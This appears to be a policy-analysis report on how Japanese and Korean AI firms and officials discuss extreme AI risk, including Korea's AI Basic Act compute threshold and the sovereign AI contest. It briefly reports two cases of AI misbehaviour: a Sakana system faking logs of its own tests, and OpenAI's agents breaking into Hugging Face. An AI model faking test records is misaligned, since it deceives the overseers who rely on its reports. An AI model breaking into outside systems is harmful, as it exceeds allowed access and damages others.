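Ha's opening talk at the symposium covered history, efficiency and national capability. He described a plan to refine models through a self-improvement loop run by an AI Scientist, but did not mention people losing control of it. On a podcast in February, he had argued for letting AI evolve instead of building ever bigger models, according to the programme notes of Eye on AI (2026). Both ideas are about making AI more capable. His 2025 interview on cheating is closer to safety, though cheating on a test is far less serious than a catastrophe.

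In 2026, Ito became a founding member of a global commission for AI for Good, a United Nations initiative. The appointment gives him a part in international discussions of AI, but it isn't evidence of his opinion of superintelligence. Jones's role in inventing the Transformer isn't evidence of his view of the risks either.

Schmidhuber, who joined Sakana in September as chief scientific adviser, will help guide the RSI Lab. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) calls him the "father" of modern AI and links that word to a 2023 Guardian article. In the headline, he says that the rise of AI is inevitable but that people should not fear it. Clune also thinks it is inevitable, but draws a much more anxious conclusion.

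No Japanese company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so Sakana never promised to publish a safety framework. No title on its blog up to November 2026 announces one, although the company could have published one elsewhere. The nearest equivalent on the blog is the set of promises about the RSI Lab, which concern openness and engineering and leave Sakana free to decide when a self-improving system has become too dangerous to run.

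### NTT and the Yomiuri on the collapse of social order

NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun Holdings published a joint proposal on generative AI on 8 April 2024, six weeks before the Seoul summit. They had been studying the subject together since the previous autumn, with support from a research centre at Keio University, according to *Yomiuri Shimbun, NTT Announce Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI* (2024).

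The full text of NTT's *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI* (2024) describes a worst case in which "democracy and social order could collapse, resulting in wars". The proposal argues that this could follow from a loss of trust. Generative AI produces convincing mistakes, and people believe them. Journalists and scholars have been rewarded with money or recognition for checking facts, but those rewards may disappear when false material is cheap and plentiful. People then stop trusting information, and eventually one another.

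Under the heading "Humans cannot fully control this technology", the proposal also discusses chatbots that lie "with confidence", bias, copyright and people who are "easily fooled". The heading means that developers can't guarantee a correct answer, although it sounds like a warning about loss of control. The two companies later use "out-of-control" to describe the relationship between AI and the attention economy, the business of competing for people's time online.

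Press summaries made this harder to see. Fortune (2024) wrote that unchecked AI could bring about "the collapse of society as we know it". TelecomTV's *How serious is the GenAI threat to society?* attributed the possible collapse to "the current inability to fully control the technology". Neither is exactly wrong, but someone who read only the second might imagine an AI that resists its operators.

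The worst case, war, counts as an extreme risk because it could cause mass casualties, but it would come about differently from the scenarios safety researchers usually discuss. Someone who floods an election with fabricated videos is misusing AI, but much of the damage NTT and the Yomiuri describe could happen without anyone intending serious harm. The early steps are plausible, but the proposal offers little support for the last one, from distrust to war. It gives no estimate of how likely that step is and doesn't explain why a distrustful society would start fighting.

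The Yomiuri also has a commercial interest in the argument, since the proposal calls for enforceable copyright protection and incentives to provide sound information, both of which would help a newspaper. That is a reason to examine the claim about incentives carefully, but the worry about false information doesn't depend on it.

The two companies wanted binding laws on the use of generative AI in elections and security, and mostly softer rules elsewhere, at least at first. They supported Originator Profile, a technology meant to help people identify who published something online. They also wanted several AIs of equal rank, so that the systems would check one another and nobody would have to depend on just one. Comparing answers from several chatbots could help a voter spot a false claim.

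Sakana has built a system for Japan's communications ministry that helps detect false information on social media, the danger NTT and the Yomiuri feared most. It also now works in defence, part of the security field in which they wanted strict legal limits. At an award ceremony in September 2026, the company told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi how it was applying AI to a military command and control system, and argued that combining small, efficient models could suit Japan better than relying on giant infrastructure.

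## What does Korea's AI Basic Act require for the most powerful systems?

Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess the risks, prepare for accidents and report to the science minister. These duties are legally binding, unlike the promises made in Seoul. But the largest Korean models were probably trained with a tenth of that computation or less, so a Korean executive can obey the Act without saying or doing anything about extreme risk.

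### One law with two purposes

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title names two aims, developing AI and creating a foundation for trust in it. Article 1 lists human rights, dignity and quality of life alongside "strengthening national competitiveness" (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), 2025).

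Most of the Act is about promoting AI. The official English list of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026), shows 17 articles on developing the technology and the industry, including training data, start-ups and data centres. Another ten cover ethics and trustworthiness, and only one of those, Article 32, deals specifically with the safety of the most powerful systems.

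Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes the Act's combination of support for AI and regulation as a political bargain. Officials at the science ministry implied to him that they mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting AI and needed the regulations to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. Park, a law professor, knows this history well but also took a side in it. He advised the ministry against copying the European Union's approach and later helped draft proposals to amend the Act.

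### The three sets of duties

| Duties | When they apply | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A product uses generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance and label AI-generated content |
| High-impact AI | AI used in a listed area could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep people in charge and keep records |
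| Safety | Training used at least 10²⁶ operations, and the system meets the minister's further criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks, respond to incidents and report to the minister |

The transparency duties apply to companies that provide AI services, including foreign ones, not to ordinary users. According to Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*, a broadcaster that makes a clip with someone else's AI tool is not liable either. These rules mostly address deception. Cho reports that police recorded 3,411 online sexual crimes in the year to October 2025, 35.2 percent of which involved deepfakes.

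Whether a system counts as high-impact AI depends on where people use it. In CSET's translation, the act lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and loans, and allows a presidential decree to add more. The same model is high-impact AI when it decides who gets a mortgage but not when it writes poems. Naver borrowed this category for the "special domains" in its 2026 framework.

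The rules for high-impact AI could prevent some very large accidents, such as one caused by a faulty system running a nuclear plant's safety controls. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the September 2025 drafts expected operators to define when people could step in, and to have ways to interrupt the system and undo its actions. But the ten areas don't include weapons research or hacking, so a general chatbot wouldn't count as high-impact AI just because it could help with either.

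### The computing threshold and the minister's criteria

The safety duties in Article 32 instead depend on how much computation went into training. The ministry's draft decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), published by the law firm Cooley five days after the Act took effect, gives the same figure. About 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would need nearly four months to perform that many operations. An English translation of the announcement by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) mistakenly refers to operations "per second", but the threshold measures total operations, not speed.

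Lawyers have disagreed about whether training computation alone is enough to bring a system under these requirements. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* interprets the draft as requiring both at least 10²⁶ operations and a match with criteria that the minister sets based on the state of the technology and the degree of risk. Baker Botts reads the tests as alternatives, so the minister could also designate a risky system trained with less computation.

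Chambers' reading fits the Act better. Article 32 applies to systems whose cumulative training computation exceeds a set standard, according to the *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group. A decree could lower that standard, but dropping it for a particular model would be hard to justify. On this reading, a small model that was unusually good at designing poisons would escape the safety duties, and so might a very large one if the minister's criteria left it out.

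According to Park, the ministry's rules place the duty on the developer. If Google's Gemini crossed the threshold, Google would have to assess it, and Samsung would not take on that duty by putting Gemini on its phones.

### What a covered developer must do

A covered developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks across the system's whole life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents. Baker Botts describes the detailed drafts of September 2025, under which the developer would report to the ministry:

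- within three months of confirmation that the duty applies;
- within one month of a major change or a new risk;
- within seven days of a serious incident; and
- once a year after the first report.

The drafts also called for companies to define how severe an incident was, stop or withdraw a faulty release where necessary, and tell users. Companies were then to study the cause and update their list of risks. The drafts covered risks including misuse and "autonomy", so a developer following them would have had reason to consider weapons and loss of control. The ministry issued its final safety guidelines on 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* reports that the final guidelines cover "reasonably foreseeable risks" and continuous monitoring.

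Guidelines of this kind are not binding, so a company could assess risk another way, but the Act itself requires it to submit the results. FPF notes that the results go to the minister, not the public, so outsiders may never learn what a company found.

The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000. Samsung earned that much in operating profit roughly every four seconds in the first three months of 2026. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three offences that can bring a fine: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative, and ignoring a government order. Based on this list, a company that never assessed its model's risks could be fined for that only if it refused a ministry order to comply.

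Park writes that the ministry can order a company to suspend an activity as well as make corrections. A company that had to withdraw its main model for a month might lose far more than the 30 million won fine.

The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not investigate or penalise companies, according to CoinGeek's *South Korea’s AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026), citing The Korea Herald. The grace period therefore lasts until at least 22 January 2027.

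### Whether any Korean model reaches the threshold

Engineers estimate a model's training computation by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so engineers count only those active parameters.

LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, and the "A37B" in its full name indicates that 37 billion are active. Suppose LG trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models. The estimate is then:

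6 × 37 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 8 percent of the threshold. The number of tokens is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because LG would have needed about 450 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. Later training, such as rewarding the model for good answers, adds to the total, but it would have to use more than eleven times as much computation as the first stage to reach the threshold.

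Using all 750 billion parameters by mistake would give 1.6 × 10²⁶ and make LG's model look as though the law covered it.

SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters in total. If it was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, it would have to use about 463 billion of those parameters for each token to reach the threshold. If it uses about 5 percent of them, as LG's model does, its training compute is 7 percent of the threshold. The largest Samsung model in the leaked phone software appears to have 30 billion parameters, so training it on the same number of tokens would take at most 6.5 percent of the threshold.

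So the safety duties probably cover no Korean company at present, though Naver or Kakao could in principle have trained a much larger model than those they have described. LG's model would also fall just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, under the same assumption about its data. A company starting at LG's estimated level and quadrupling its training computation every year would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little under two years.

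The systems most likely to be covered are American. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, so a foreign developer cannot avoid it by training its models outside Korea. OpenAI and Google are also large enough that they must appoint a representative in Korea, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). Whether a particular model is covered depends on the minister's criteria.

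### What companies asked for

Park writes that Naver and Kakao liked the parts of the Act that support industry and worried about the parts that regulate it. Start-ups complained of the burden, and many were unaware of the rules or unprepared for them. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the Startup Alliance, said "There's a bit of resentment" and that companies were asking why they had to be the first to do this, according to The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*.

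American companies made the most detailed requests. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, asked in 2025 for simpler reporting and no compulsory outside certification, according to Park. It also wanted the high-impact rules to apply to finished systems instead of the models inside them. That December, it sent the ministry another opinion, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)* (2025). Another American trade group, CCIA (2025), asked the ministry to separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that use it in their services.

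That last request was reasonable. The company that trains a model and a bank that uses it need different rules, because the company knows how the model behaves in tests and the bank knows which customers it turns down. Park, a critic of the Act, agrees that the law blurs the two roles.

Park's account of what industry wanted does not mention Samsung or LG. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister when the Act took effect, had previously led AI research at LG, so he was at least familiar with the company's concerns, but that isn't evidence of what LG asked for.

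The requests Park lists concern definitions, labels and paperwork, which is understandable because those rules would affect far more products than the safety duties. None mentions mass casualties or loss of control. Companies had little reason to object to a threshold that their models did not reach, so the absence of objections doesn't show that they supported strict rules for dangerous AI.

### Civil society's objections and the government's replies

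Civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, wanted a stricter law with outright bans on some uses of AI, as in the European Union. They also opposed a clause that would have made "allow first, regulate later" a legal principle. The National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the clause in 2023, and lawmakers eventually did.

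When the ministry presented the draft decree in November 2025, civil society called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). One complaint was that the safety duties covered too few systems. The worked estimate supports that complaint for Korean models, but a threshold that exempts weaker models is not necessarily a mistake, because making every start-up write a plan for catastrophe would take a lot of time and prevent very little.

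A deeper problem is that most of the Act's duties are owed to "users", who are often not the people an AI system affects. Park explains that the ministry counts a business that deploys an AI system as a user. If a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the hospital is the user and the patient is an affected person, whom the Act protects directly only through the impact assessment for high-impact AI. This matters a great deal for extreme risk, because almost none of the people killed by a virus designed with AI would be the AI company's customers.

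Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's deputy minister for AI policy, answered critics by saying that lawmakers had passed the law to have a foundation for further discussion. "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," he said, according to CoinGeek. He added that the aim was "not to stop AI development through regulation". The chairman of parliament's judiciary committee had made a similar argument in December 2024, calling for moving ahead "with the passenger doors open" and fixing the gaps later, as Park quotes him.

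These replies justify passing an incomplete law, but they do not explain why this part should be incomplete. The ministry was more specific with industry, promising to keep looking for ways to reduce the burden and describing its approach as "minimum necessary regulation".

### Amendments and guidance in 2026

The first changes in 2026 concerned access to AI. The law firm Shin & Kim explains in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) that an amendment encouraged public bodies to adopt AI and required policymakers to listen to people who have difficulty using it. A draft decree extended this group to job seekers, farmers and women returning to work. Most of these changes were due to take effect on 21 July. That day, 서 reported that companies were still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI.

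The regulatory duties may change. In February the presidential council on AI strategy (국가인공지능전략위원회) published a national plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Park writes that under item 34 the ministry is to amend the Act and correct structural flaws. On 6 November the council decided to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. It made an exception for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover and for which the council wants a separate law. Some of the most dangerous uses of AI will therefore stay outside the Act even if the threshold changes.

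In August several ministries jointly issued a set of ethics principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026). The preface groups the problems of AI by whether they affect individuals, society or humanity. Under humanity, it lists the burden on resources and the environment and the effects on future generations, but not weapons or loss of control, although the ministries published it less than six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The closest it comes to either is a warning that individuals may rely on AI too much and lose some of their autonomy.

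On 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised the problem of AI agents more directly at an event in Seoul that 김 (2026) covered in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang said the Act does not make clear who has to manage which AI, and that it lacks good procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI acting on its own causes an accident. For example, if an agent built on one company's model and sold by another emptied a customer's bank account, each company could blame the other.

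In October, Amazon's cloud business presented the Act's first year, with its emphasis on guidance over punishment, as an example for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. The Act regulates Amazon, so the company has an obvious reason to like a year without fines. Its praise is little evidence of whether the safety duties work, since the ministry had promised not to enforce them yet.

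### The AI Safety Institute

Article 12 of the Act provides for an AI Safety Institute to protect lives, health and property from the risks of AI. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body. The safety institute can study models and work with companies, and it plans a risk management system with Kakao, LG and Naver, but the orders that Park describes come from the ministry.

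The institute's *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, by 최, 송 and colleagues, translates the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI into Korean and explains it. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should examine four dangers, including loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The guide gives Korean companies a clearer account of extreme risk than the articles of their own law do, but it is for information only and creates no duties in Korea.

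### What the Act requires when a model is dangerous

Suppose LG discovers that a new model, trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The AI Basic Act's safety duties would not apply, because the model was trained with too little computation. If LG offered it as a general chatbot, the high-impact rules probably wouldn't apply either. The transparency rules would require LG to tell users that the model's output is AI-generated. The Act would not stop the release, though other laws, such as those on chemical weapons, might.

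If LG had a model above the threshold that met the minister's criteria, it would have to assess the model's risks, reduce them and send the results to the minister. It would not have to publish the results or state in advance what level of risk would make it stop. In Seoul, Naver and Samsung promised to set such a level and to stop if they reached it, so the voluntary commitments require more on paper. An important advantage of the Act is that an official outside the company would see the results and could order changes.

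The Act did not require LG to list self-replication among its risks or Naver to write about the disempowerment of humanity in 2024, so it cannot explain why they did. It may help explain the more ordinary statements by Naver, LG and SK Telecom. All three have referred to the Act and were preparing for the duties most likely to affect them, which concern users, labels and areas of use.

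## How far does industrial policy explain what executives say?

Industrial policy explains a good deal of what Korean executives and officials say about the benefits of AI. It also helps explain why the danger they describe is often having no powerful AI of their own. It explains much less about which companies name extreme risks. LG, one of three companies for which the government rents chips, has published the longest list of such risks in Korea.

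### What the claim predicts

The industrial policy explanation is that executives describe AI as a national opportunity, and its risks as problems of trust and quality, because governments fund them and buy from them. A minister who spends public money on a model wants it to be useful and reliable, so a company seeking that money has little reason to say that such models might one day kill people.

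If industrial policy explains what executives say, those at companies with state support should speak more mildly about AI's dangers than those at companies without it. A company's executives should also speak more mildly after it wins a grant or one of them joins the government.

A broader version of the claim is that companies follow whatever the government is emphasising at the time. If that is true, their executives will talk frankly about danger in a year when the government hosts a safety summit.

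### Korea's sovereign AI programme

The science ministry launched the programme in June 2025 as a contest to build Korean models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Kakao was not among them.

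On 15 January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. It said Naver had fine-tuned foreign models, but the rules required teams to train their own from scratch (The Korea Herald, *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*). The ministry offered one place to a new or returning team, but Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined to apply (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). Motif Technologies took the place and lost it on 18 August, although it had the highest Intelligence Index score of the four remaining teams. It objected and asked the ministry for the detailed scores (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026).

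The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from 768. Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) puts the cost of renting them at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. SoftBank's latest investment in OpenAI was a thousand times that amount.

A thousand of these chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in six months. That is 14 percent of the threshold for the AI Basic Act's safety duties, so the duties would not cover a model trained on the government's chips alone.

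The rent is small for a group the size of LG, but the contest also affects a company's reputation. An industry official told Nam of concerns that people would think the losers lacked technical ability. The winners can expect the government to use their models, and that use may be worth more to them than the chips.

### Whether the contest tested safety

The ministry did test safety, but gave it little weight. In August it allotted 40 of 100 points to benchmarks, 35 to outside experts' judgement and 25 to users' opinions. Fifteen of the benchmark points came from a public agency's test of seven areas, one of which was safety, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. If the seven areas counted equally, safety was worth about two points out of 100.

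The four teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on that test, and SK Telecom came first with 13.4. The best and worst teams were therefore at most 1.4 points apart across all seven areas, so safety scores probably had little effect on which teams advanced.

Teams could also gain from good risk management elsewhere in the evaluation. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry said LG's model rated highly for reliability and risk management. LG also received the highest score from the experts, 29.5 out of 35. An ambitious company therefore had some reason to show the government that it took danger seriously, the opposite of what the claim assumes.

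The experts checked that each model met a minimum standard of originality, but 서 mentions no such minimum for safety. Under the rules as reported, a team could lose its place for building on a foreign model, as Naver did, while a team whose model gave good advice on making nerve agents might have lost only a point or two.

### Two laboratory heads who joined the government

Ha Jung-woo ran Naver's AI research until June 2025, when he became the first presidential secretary for AI. He resigned in April 2026 to run for parliament and lost. The president brought him back on 30 August as standing vice chairman of the national council on AI strategy, 김 reported in Segye Ilbo. Bae Kyung-hoon led LG AI Research before he became science minister in 2025, and he was still in office in October 2026. As minister, he oversees a contest in which his former laboratory is competing, though outside experts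 and users awarded 60 of the 100 points in August.

Other executives have made similar moves. In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung nominated Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of Naver, as prime minister, according to The News International's *South Korea picks former Naver CEO to lead its AI transformation* (2026). In November the ministry appointed Kim Se-woong, a former Kakao vice president, to lead 61 people who will build AI services for the public, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-Kakao AI executive named head of public AI services task force* (2026).

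Ha's views changed little when he entered government. In August 2024, while still at Naver, he warned that Korea might lose the AI race. He advised lawmakers to pass smaller laws promoting the industry instead of focusing on one all-encompassing AI law. MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024) adds that he described sovereign AI as a business model that had already won Naver contracts from countries worried about depending on the superpowers.

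Two years later, Ha made nearly the same case in terms of national security. In July 2026, a month after the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5, he told business leaders that countries were starting to manage the best AI models as they manage nuclear weapons, according to Herald Business' *AI models now strategic assets like nuclear weapons* (2026). He held no office at the time. He was arguing that Korea needed a strong model of its own in case others withheld theirs, not warning of mass casualties. He repeated the argument on his first full day in the new job. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Disparities in access to leading AI models could cause gaps in national capabilities."

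Ha's career is therefore poor evidence that government posts change what executives say. If anything, a sales argument from Naver became part of national policy. His statements at Naver are also an imperfect baseline, because he was already advising the state then. His slides from April 2024 list him as a member of a science ministry committee and chair of a subcommittee that reported to the president.

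While at LG, Bae spoke mostly about ethics and business. In May 2024, the week he signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge, he said that AI safety required researchers and policymakers to become more aware of ethics (LG (2024)). That July he told a forum of chief executives to oversee AI personally "before it's too late" (The Asia Business Daily, *Baek Gyeonghun, Head of LG AI Research Institute, "New Version of ExaOne* (2024)). He was discussing how LG's companies used AI, so he presumably meant too late to compete.

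As minister, he has spoken more strongly about both speed and danger. On 16 September 2026, four days after Dario Amodei's essay, he wrote, "We cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development." The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026) reports his argument that slowing down means something different for a country that is still catching up. In the Korean text, which iNews24 quotes at greater length, he also listed the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI among problems that deserve serious thought. He called for a firm foot on the accelerator in research and industry, and for working brakes.

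Bae did not explain what the brakes would be or when to use them, but a working brake goes further than ethics awareness. He may have become franker because of the job, or because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

Lim Woo-hyung, the head of Bae's former laboratory at LG, said on 14 September, two days before Bae's post, that AI development must continue despite the concerns. Bae's position was almost the same, so his being a minister isn't needed to explain it. LG's place in the contest might explain Lim's view, since a company competing for government chips has an obvious reason not to ask for a slower pace.

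### Japan's AI law, plan and subsidies

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law mainly promotes AI research and use. Companies are asked to cooperate with government policy but face no fines if they don't. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. The law has no computing threshold like Korea's, so it gives Japanese developers no legal reason to write about extreme risk.

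The Act also created a headquarters for AI strategy under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. The plan's goal is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

The subsidies began before the law. In February 2024 the industry ministry started GENIAC, a programme that helps developers pay for computing, and Sakana AI was among the first companies it chose. Later that year the ministry promised SoftBank up to ¥42.1 billion towards computing equipment for AI.

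Sakana's case counts against the claim because the company has talked about national opportunity and published alarming results in the same year. Its researchers reported in 2025, after the company had received state support, that the Darwin Gödel Machine had faked logs of its own tests. The government is also a customer, since Sakana works for the communications ministry and in defence. Sakana has adopted the government's theme too, and David Ha (no relation to Ha Jung-woo) has spoken at length about Japan's AI sovereignty.

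NTT fits the claim even less well. The Japanese state owns about a third of its shares, yet in April 2024 NTT and the Yomiuri warned that AI could cause social order to collapse and asked for binding laws on some of its uses. The government chose a much softer law the following year.

### Son's dealings with governments

Masayoshi Son has dealt with at least three governments since the start of 2025. Two weeks after announcing Stargate with Donald Trump, he and Sam Altman met Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba. The official notice, *Meeting with Mr. SON Masayoshi and Mr. Sam Altman* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025), records only that they met.

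On 5 December 2025, after he met President Lee in Seoul, Lee's office said Korea would work with SoftBank's chip designer, Arm, to train 1,400 chip specialists. A presidential adviser said this would strengthen the parts of the chip industry where Korea is weak, according to SpaceDaily. A month earlier, Lee had promised to triple spending on AI so that Korea could become one of the world's top three AI powers.

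Son's reassurance to Lee about people becoming fish suited his business interests, since Lee's government wanted to work with Son's company. But Son had told his shareholders much the same thing in 2024, so he did not invent it for Lee.

The Kyoto event of 4 October 2026 fits the claim less well. Constantin reports that Washington launched a declaration there, the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which describes a future where robotic laboratories run hundreds of experiments at once, and that its supporters include Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Son spoke beside Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, but the report does not describe any role for Son or SoftBank in the initiative.

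Less than three weeks before Son spoke, Trump had dismissed concerns about AI safety as "a hoax", according to The Korea Times. Son still warned that superintelligence could become "super dangerous". An executive who wanted only to please Washington would have talked about curing diseases. Although the warning carried little risk for Son, since he asked governments to cooperate and did not ask OpenAI to do anything, he gave it in an awkward place.

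The US government's new name for AI, "super intelligence", has caused confusion in Korea too. Trump signed an order promoting the term on 29 September. A week later, Bae used it in parliament, and his ministry had to explain that Korea did not plan to adopt it, according to *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (Lee, 2026).

### Did language change after a law, a grant or an appointment?

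The table compares statements from before and after each event. It can show whether someone's language changed, but not why.

| Event | Before | After | Milder about danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana joins GENIAC, 2024 | Little on record | Reports that its system faked logs, 2025 | No |
| LG joins the sovereign AI programme, 2025 | General ethics principles, 2022 | A risk list with weapons and self-replication, February 2026 | No, more explicit |
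| Ha Jung-woo enters government, June 2025 | Fear of losing the race, August 2024 | Fear of export controls, August 2026 | No clear change |
| Bae enters government, 2025 | Safety through ethics awareness, May 2024 | No slowing down, but working brakes, September 2026 | No, slightly more explicit |
| Naver leaves the programme, January 2026 | Framework covering loss of control, June 2024 | Framework without it, July 2026 | Yes |
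| AI Basic Act takes effect, January 2026 | The same Naver framework of 2024 | A framework that borrows the Act's categories | Yes |

Only Naver clearly softened its language, and it did so after losing its place in the programme. If sponsorship had been keeping Naver quiet, it should have felt freer to talk about danger in 2026. The AI Basic Act is a better explanation, since Naver cited the law and changes in its products as reasons. But Naver still sells sovereign AI to other governments, so it still has an interest in pleasing officials.

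A comparison between companies also shows no clear link between sponsorship and how frankly they discuss AI risk. Of the two large groups still in the contest, LG has written about extreme risk in detail and SK Telecom has not. Of the two outside it, Naver left loss of control out of its latest framework, and Kakao has mostly tested for harmful content. Four companies are too few to rule out an effect.

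The broader version of the claim explains Naver's 2024 framework much better. Naver wrote about the "disempowerment of the human species" within weeks of the AI Seoul Summit, which its own government had hosted. President Yoon Suk Yeol opened that summit by recalling the previous one, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in Britain (Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*). Naver had also just signed a document that required a framework on severe risks. By 2026, both the government and Naver were talking mainly about competitiveness.

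Choi Soo-yeon, Naver's chief executive, was already combining the two themes in 2024. On 5 June, twelve days before the framework appeared, she gave her speech describing AI as a "game changer" that raises concerns. The Korea Herald's *Naver CEO affirms commitment to develop safe, sovereign AI* (2024) mentions both safety and sovereignty in its headline. Talking about a national opportunity evidently did not stop the company from naming an extreme risk in the same month.

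LG is the main difficulty for the broader version of this explanation, because it became more explicit about danger as the government turned towards competition. LG AI Research's *LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서* (2026) draws on a UNESCO recommendation and on ethics standards that the Korean government issued in 2020, but its list of 226 risks goes well beyond the ethics principles that Korea's ministries published in August 2026.

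Policy has had a clearer effect on which danger people put first. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that when the ministry announced the results of the August round, the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said export controls had made a strong Korean model more urgent for national security and economic sovereignty. Ha and Bae also warn about what happens to countries without frontier AI, and the heads of LG's laboratory warn of a winner-takes-all race. The worry is reasonable, since Washington did restrict a model. It is also a reason to build faster, whereas worry about loss of control is often a reason to slow down.

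### Other explanations

These companies may say little about extreme risk because they don't make the most capable models. The best Korean model still trailed the leader on the Intelligence Index by 16 points in August, down from 19 in January, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. That gap is a good reason for a company not to treat its own chatbot as a threat to humanity, but it doesn't explain why some companies say more than others. LG says the most about catastrophe, yet its model had the lowest score of the four Korean models in the August evaluation round.

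A company's products explain those differences better. Kakao runs a messaging service, and in 2026 it tested two small models for problems such as sexual content, violence and crime. 정's *카카오 경량 언어모델 '카나나-2', 글로벌 모델 안전성 앞섰다* reports that the larger one scored 0.70, against 0.66 for a similar Google model. LG's laboratory aims its models at industries such as power generation, chemicals and biotechnology, and its list of risks includes chemical weapons and attacks on power grids. Naver is an exception, because its 2024 framework discusses the disempowerment of humanity, which a search and shopping company had no commercial need to do.

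Kakao's tests also show how hard it is to separate the influence of customers from that of government. Kakao built the benchmark with a university and a standards body as part of a science ministry project. A messaging company would probably test for sexual content anyway, but the ministry helped determine which dangers Kakao could measure. Kakao says it will extend the tests to AI agents, which may bring the tests closer to covering loss of control.

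Some executives may also have said more about danger than the public record contains. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, LG's chief AI scientist, Lee Hong-lak, sat on a panel whose topics included existential threats from advanced AI. LG mentions the panel in the last sentence of its announcement and doesn't report anything he said. There is even less evidence of what Samsung's Lee Jae-yong, Kakao's Chung Shin-a and SK's Chey Tae-won think. Their silence doesn't prove that they're indifferent or afraid of offending a minister.

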